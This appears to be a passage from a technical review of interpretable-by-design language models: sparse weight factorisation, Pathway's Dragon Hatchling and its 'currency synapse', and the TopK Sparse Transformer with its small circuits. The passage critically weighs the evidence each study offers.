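Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, combine the two ideas. They approximate each dense matrix as the product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$, so each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses the factors to reproduce the layer's output on a small sample of text, without training a separate network.

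Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small with a close match took a few thousand tokens of text, while methods that train a replacement needed about a million. The resulting circuits also had fewer edges than transcoder circuits that performed equally well on four tasks. Part of this advantage comes from how edges were counted. A transcoder feature connects to nearly every input and output, so even a circuit with few features has many edges.

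They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the result with a sparse model they had trained from scratch.

| Model | Text used (tokens) | Non-zero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

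The fine-tuned factors matched the sparse model's loss with less than 1% of the text. On two tasks, circuits from the factors and from the sparse model were about equally good. On the other two, including the Mary and John task, removing the circuits built from factors did harm, but removing the sparse model's circuits did little or none.

This comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's models. Yan and colleagues turned off sparse activations, and nearly a third of the weights in their sparse model were non-zero, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest Python models. Their circuits also depend on replacing everything outside the circuit with averages, so the circuits could have the same faults as those found in the replication. In the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix.

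One version of the method uses only the weights, without any text. Yan and colleagues suggest applying it throughout training to see how circuits form, but leave this for future work. The factors are not unique, and different starting values or sparsity levels can give different units, so comparing checkpoints would again require a baseline from repeated runs on one checkpoint.

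## Dragon Hatchling and the Sparse Transformer

Weight-sparse models limit how many connections each neuron has. Two other designs limit how many neurons are active at once, which their developers say makes the models' internals easier to interpret. Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a new kind of language model that its developer, the AI company Pathway, compares to the brain. The Sparse Transformer is a small transformer with one change to its MLP layers.

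Calling a model's knowledge "interpretable by design" requires three things. First, a person must be able to say what activates a unit (a neuron or connection) and what it then contributes. Second, the trained connections between units must also be readable, because a fact links one thing to another. Third, the resulting explanation must predict what the model does with new inputs, including its mistakes. The explanation of the bracket counter in OpenAI's weight-sparse model passed a small test of this third requirement when it correctly predicted errors on long lists.

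### Two rules for a changing memory

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) starts from two simple rules. Each neuron has a non-negative activity, and $\sigma(i,j)$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$.

- An active neuron supports others through its connections. If neuron $i$ has activity $X(i)$, it adds $X(i)\,\sigma(i,j)$ to the support for neuron $j$.
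- Joint activity strengthens a connection. If neuron $i$ is active with strength $Y(i)$ and neuron $j$ then becomes active with strength $X(j)$, $\sigma(i,j)$ rises by $Y(i)\,X(j)$.

The second rule is a form of Hebbian learning, an idea from neuroscience often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together".

Suppose the connection $\sigma(i,j)$ has a strength of 0.2 and neuron $i$ has an activity of 0.5. Neuron $i$ then gives neuron $j$ 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of support. Neuron $j$ also gets support from elsewhere and reaches an activity of 0.6. The connection grows by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which brings it to 0.5. The next time neuron $i$ has an activity of 0.5, it gives neuron $j$ 0.25 of support. Connections can also fade. If this one lost 10% of its strength with every token, it would fall to about 0.17 after ten tokens.

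These connections change while the model processes a text. The model also has connections that are set during ordinary training and stay fixed afterwards.

### The version that runs on GPUs

A full table of connections would be huge. The smallest model in the main comparison has 32,768 neurons, so $\sigma$ would need more than a billion entries per layer. Kosowski and colleagues therefore train a version called BDH-GPU, which never builds this table. It stores a compressed state, $\rho=E\sigma$, where the trained matrix $E$ reduces each list of 32,768 numbers to 256. Leaving out normalisation, layer $l$ works as follows:

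$$x_l=x_{l-1}+\mathrm{ReLU}(D_xE\,y_{l-1})$$
$$y_l=\mathrm{ReLU}(D_y\,\rho_l\,x_l)\odot x_l$$
$$\rho_l\leftarrow\left(\rho_l+E\,y_{l-1}\,x_l^{\top}\right)U$$

The vectors $x$ and $y$ each hold one activity value per neuron. The first line uses fixed weights to compute $x$. The second line reads the state and multiplies the result by $x$, entry by entry, so a neuron can have a non-zero $y$ only if its $x$ is non-zero. The third line adds the new pairing of $y$ and $x$ to the state, and $U$ makes older entries fade or rotate. Nearly all the trained weights are in $E$, $D_x$ and $D_y$, which every layer shares.

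The one difference from the simple rules is that the equations use a strengthened connection in the opposite direction, so when neuron $j$ becomes active again, it brings back the earlier activity of neuron $i$. The state thus works as a kind of attention, with $x$ as the key and $y$ as the value.

Kosowski and colleagues report that only about 5% of the $y$ values are non-zero, although training did not penalise activity. In one experiment, they gave a model a random eight-letter word eight times in a row. In the second layer, 4 to 7.5% of neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% during the repetitions.

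The abstract gives a range of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, but the main comparison covers six sizes from 25 to 800 million. The models and GPT-2-style transformers learned to predict and translate European Parliament proceedings in English, Polish and Czech. The version that matched the transformer at every size, BDH-GPU′, has extra gates and combines predictions from all its layers. These results are decent evidence that the design can compete with a 2019 architecture on one narrow kind of text, but they don't show whether people can interpret the model.

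### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues call the entries of $\sigma$ "synapses", and they claim to have found monosemantic ones. They examined layer 5 of an eight-layer model with 49,152 neurons, trained on parliamentary proceedings in English paired with French, Spanish and Portuguese. Because the running model stores only $\rho$, they recomputed $\sigma$ from the recorded activity of the neurons. They then searched $\sigma$ for entries that separated sentences about a concept from other sentences.

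"The Dragon Hatchling" shows two synapses, one for currencies and one for countries. In the examples, each synapse's value rises abruptly after a relevant word. The currency synapse responds to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it does not depend on a single spelling or language.

Only the currency synapse got a statistical test. The researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. Comparing every sentence in the first group with every sentence in the second gives 2,500 pairs. The count of pairs in which the currency sentence had the higher value was 2,368, or 95%. (The usual measure of association would then be 0.89, though the paper prints 0.86.)

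The result is unlikely to be luck. The search covered at least 150 million possible pairs of neurons, but the reported probability of such a result by chance is below $10^{-14}$, and multiplying this by 150 million still gives less than two in a million.

The test is much weaker evidence that the synapse is monosemantic, because the test uses only one kind of contrast. A synapse that responded to trade, prices or banks would probably also separate these two groups. Better controls would include sentences about the economy that name no currency, and sentences that use a currency word in another sense, such as "She bought a pound of apples". Researchers would also need to check what else raises the synapse's value in ordinary text.

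Another problem is that a search over so many pairs of neurons might find a synapse that matches almost any category, even one that plays no role in the model's computation. A synapse grows only when its two neurons are active together, so it can be more selective than either. Suppose one neuron responds to currencies and animals, and another to currencies and the weather. Both are polysemantic, but their connection grows mainly when the text mentions a currency. Running the same search on an untrained model, or for an arbitrary category of sentences, would show how easily such matches arise.

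Kosowski and colleagues also report no intervention on a synapse. They could have strengthened the currency synapse during a sentence about fishing and checked whether the model became more likely to mention money. A large effect from one synapse is doubtful because the state $\rho$ is compressed. The synapse is one contribution to a list of 256 numbers, which also holds contributions from every other neuron connected to the same partner. Without an intervention, the evidence about the currency synapse is only correlational, like evidence from a probe.

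### Readable state, unread weights

Even if the currency synapse does track the concept of currency, it is a record of the current text. The state is empty when the model starts, and a connection strengthens as the model processes relevant words. The trained weights must already encode that "livre sterling" is a currency and that its English name is "pound sterling", because otherwise the model could not respond to the French phrase as it does.

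Resetting the state $\sigma$ to zero would distinguish memory of the prompt from memory formed in training. Suppose a model reads "Liora Shane Driscoll is a worker at Google" and can then name her employer. After the reset, it can still do so only if it learned the fact in training, and a map of $\sigma$ would not show where that fact is stored.

The paper's evidence makes a small part of the state interpretable, but its evidence about the trained weights mostly concerns the network's overall structure. The strength of the fixed connection between two neurons is an entry of $D_xE$, and Kosowski and colleagues examined 67 million of these entries in a model with 24 million parameters. They expect noise from the compression to 256 numbers to dominate most entries. The 46,820 connections above a threshold of 1.2 formed clusters, and a few neurons had far more connections than the rest. The researchers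 did not match these connections to particular words or facts.

A merging experiment bears more directly on how models store knowledge. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish, made two copies, and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then joined the copies by placing their neurons side by side, without further training.

| Loss (lower is better) | Specialist model | Merged model |
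|---|---|---|
| French to English | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| English to French | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The merged model still translated into English quite well, so much of what each copy had learned survived the merge. When translating from English, however, it mixed French, Spanish and Portuguese in the same sentence. Both copies came from the same original model, which probably helped their neurons work together. The result suggests that some knowledge can be separated by groups of neurons, but it does not identify which neurons hold the translation of a given word.

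The state and the weights also stay separate over time. In BDH as Kosowski and colleagues built it, the strengthening of a synapse lasts only as long as the state and is not carried over into the weights. They discuss how a brain might turn short-term memories into lasting connections, but leave the mechanism open.

### Tests outside Pathway

No independent test of the synapse finding had turned up by early October 2026. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes an outside training run with 25.3 million parameters and 100 million tokens of Polish text. The run's stated goal was to check that the official architecture could learn and generate Polish, which it did. This supports the claim that BDH is trainable, but it isn't evidence for or against its synapses being monosemantic.

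Pathway has since concentrated on performance. According to AWS Machine Learning Blog's *Pathway’s brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2026), a later version called BDH-CQ solved 29.2% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, at $0.0007 per puzzle. In *The Post-Transformer era starts here*, Pathway gives 29.5% for the same test and claims a 97.4% success rate on hard sudokus. The company says these models reason internally instead of writing out their steps. If so, readable internals would matter more, because there would be no written reasoning to check.

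### Keeping eight neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, make a more modest change. They keep the transformer's attention layers and alter each MLP layer so that only the $K$ most active neurons contribute:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

If four neurons had activations of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0, and $K$ were 2, the layer would keep 3.1 and 2.2 and set 0.4 to zero. Its output would be 3.1 times the first neuron's output weights plus 2.2 times the third's. The weights are dense, unlike those in OpenAI's sparse models, so every neuron can take input from all 256 channels of the residual stream.

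Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The models differ only in width and in $K$. The main one has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps eight of them at each position, or about one in a thousand. Because so few are kept, a neuron that responded to many unrelated things would often displace more useful ones.

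To measure how readable the neurons are, the researchers picked 100 at random. For each, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used only that description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Ten of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
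| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Because the neurons were sampled at random, this is much better evidence than a few synapses found by a search. Comparison with the dense model of the same width also rules out width as the main cause. One sampled neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story ("learned a lesson"), another to loud noises, and another to the word "listen" when a character has not listened.

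But the test may be easier for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron fires only at "lesson" in the moral of a story, ten random silent examples will almost never contain the word, so even a crude description would score well. Silent examples that resemble the active ones, such as a sentence about a character going to a swimming lesson, would make the test harder. The score also depends only on what activates a neuron, so even a correct description may not explain how the neuron affects the output.

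### An eleven-neuron circuit

The main model predicts "eat" with 98% probability after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that could produce this prediction and found one with 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons. Some of these respond to words such as "for" and "something", and others respond to hunger or a named character. Those in later layers promote verbs or "eat" itself.

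With every other neuron set to zero, the circuit kept 95% of the probability of "eat", which is its faithfulness. Setting only the circuit's 11 neurons to zero left 20%, while removing 11 random neurons left 99.8%, so the circuit's neurons clearly matter. But the circuit doesn't include attention, so it can't explain how information about Jack's hunger reaches the end of the sentence, and it works only with the model's attention heads in place.

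The researchers repeated the search for 15 other prompts, all of which the model completed with a probability above 80%. The circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 for all but one of the 16 prompts and had a median size of 12 neurons. The effects of removing the circuits varied widely between prompts, as these examples show.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Share of the probability left after removal |
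|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 0.044 |
| eat | 11 | 0.198 |
| read | 10 | 0.596 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 |
| door | 49 | 0.016 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model predicts it almost as well without them. Korznikov and colleagues infer that other routes support the same word. Sparse activity therefore doesn't prevent the redundancy that makes circuits hard to interpret in dense models. They also chose each circuit by its performance on one prompt and reported its performance on that same prompt. A circuit could therefore work for reasons that don't apply to the full model, as pruned circuits did in the replication of OpenAI's work.

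The researchers also tested the hunger neuron directly by setting it to −5 times its usual activation. "Eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely, which fits the neuron's label. However, activations in this model can't normally be negative, so the experiment put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Turning the neuron off, or turning it on in a story about a character who isn't hungry, would be more informative.

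The study reports no circuits for the dense models, so it can't show that sparsity made these circuits small. Arora and colleagues had already found fairly small circuits of neurons in dense models.

### The cost in width and loss

The 35 models fit a simple formula for the loss, where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256:

$$L(M,K)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by $8^{0.015}$, an increase of about 3%. Making the layers 2.3 times wider would offset this increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger sparse models could be practical.

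Starting from a dense model takes more neurons and computation. The main sparse model has a loss of 1.466, which a dense model matches with an eighth as many MLP neurons. The sparse model also has to calculate the activations of all 8,192 neurons before it can pick the top eight. Neurons that almost never fire also limit width. They make up 3.5% of the main model, but 22.9% of the model that is twice as wide with the same $K$. Nobody has yet shown that the formula holds beyond five-layer models trained on children's stories.

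### A reference for other methods

Korznikov and colleagues present their model mainly as a testbed, and it may be more useful as one than as a replacement for ordinary transformers. Because its real units are known, researchers can check whether other methods find them.

They trained a transcoder, the type of network that Anthropic used to trace circuits in Haiku, to imitate one MLP layer. It had the right number of features and the right sparsity, and its error was only about 1%. But the output weights of the model's neurons had an average similarity of 0.71 to those of the closest transcoder feature, where 1 would be an exact match. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at about 0.46. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer's output well without recovering the units that the layer uses, so the features in an attribution graph may not be the model's own.

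In another experiment, they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and verbs that follow "they". This is good evidence that compression can produce superposition in a model of real language, and it suggests how much a single dense neuron may mix together.

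### How the two designs score

| Requirement | Dragon Hatchling | Sparse Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable units | Weak evidence: a few synapses found by a search, one of them tested | Good evidence for what activates neurons, less for what they contribute |
| Readable connections | Clusters in the trained weights, but no meanings | Causal links for single prompts, leaving out how attention works |
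| Predicts behaviour on new inputs | Not tested | Hardly tested: one intervention on the prompt used to find the circuit |

The Sparse Transformer does better on the first requirement, and neither design has met the other two. The second may be difficult for both, because thousands of neurons in each model communicate through only 256 channels. The neurons' activity can be sparse and easy to label while their connections still overlap. Connections are easier to inspect in OpenAI's sparse models because each unit has few of them.

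There is even less evidence about facts. Korznikov and colleagues say that world knowledge is beyond a model of this size, and the currency synapse concerns what a text has mentioned. Neither study examines which weights link a particular subject to a particular fact.

Researchers could test this by training both designs on invented biographies like those that Ou and colleagues used. They would try to identify from the weights which neurons link Liora Shane Driscoll to Google, and predict which wordings of a question about her employer the model would get wrong. Then they would remove the link and check that the model can no longer name her employer but can still name her university and other people's employers. For BDH, they would have to clear $\sigma$ before every question. Korznikov and colleagues have released the Sparse Transformer's code and checkpoints from every tenth of training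 for all 35 models, so others could also use these checkpoints to study when a neuron first takes on its final role.
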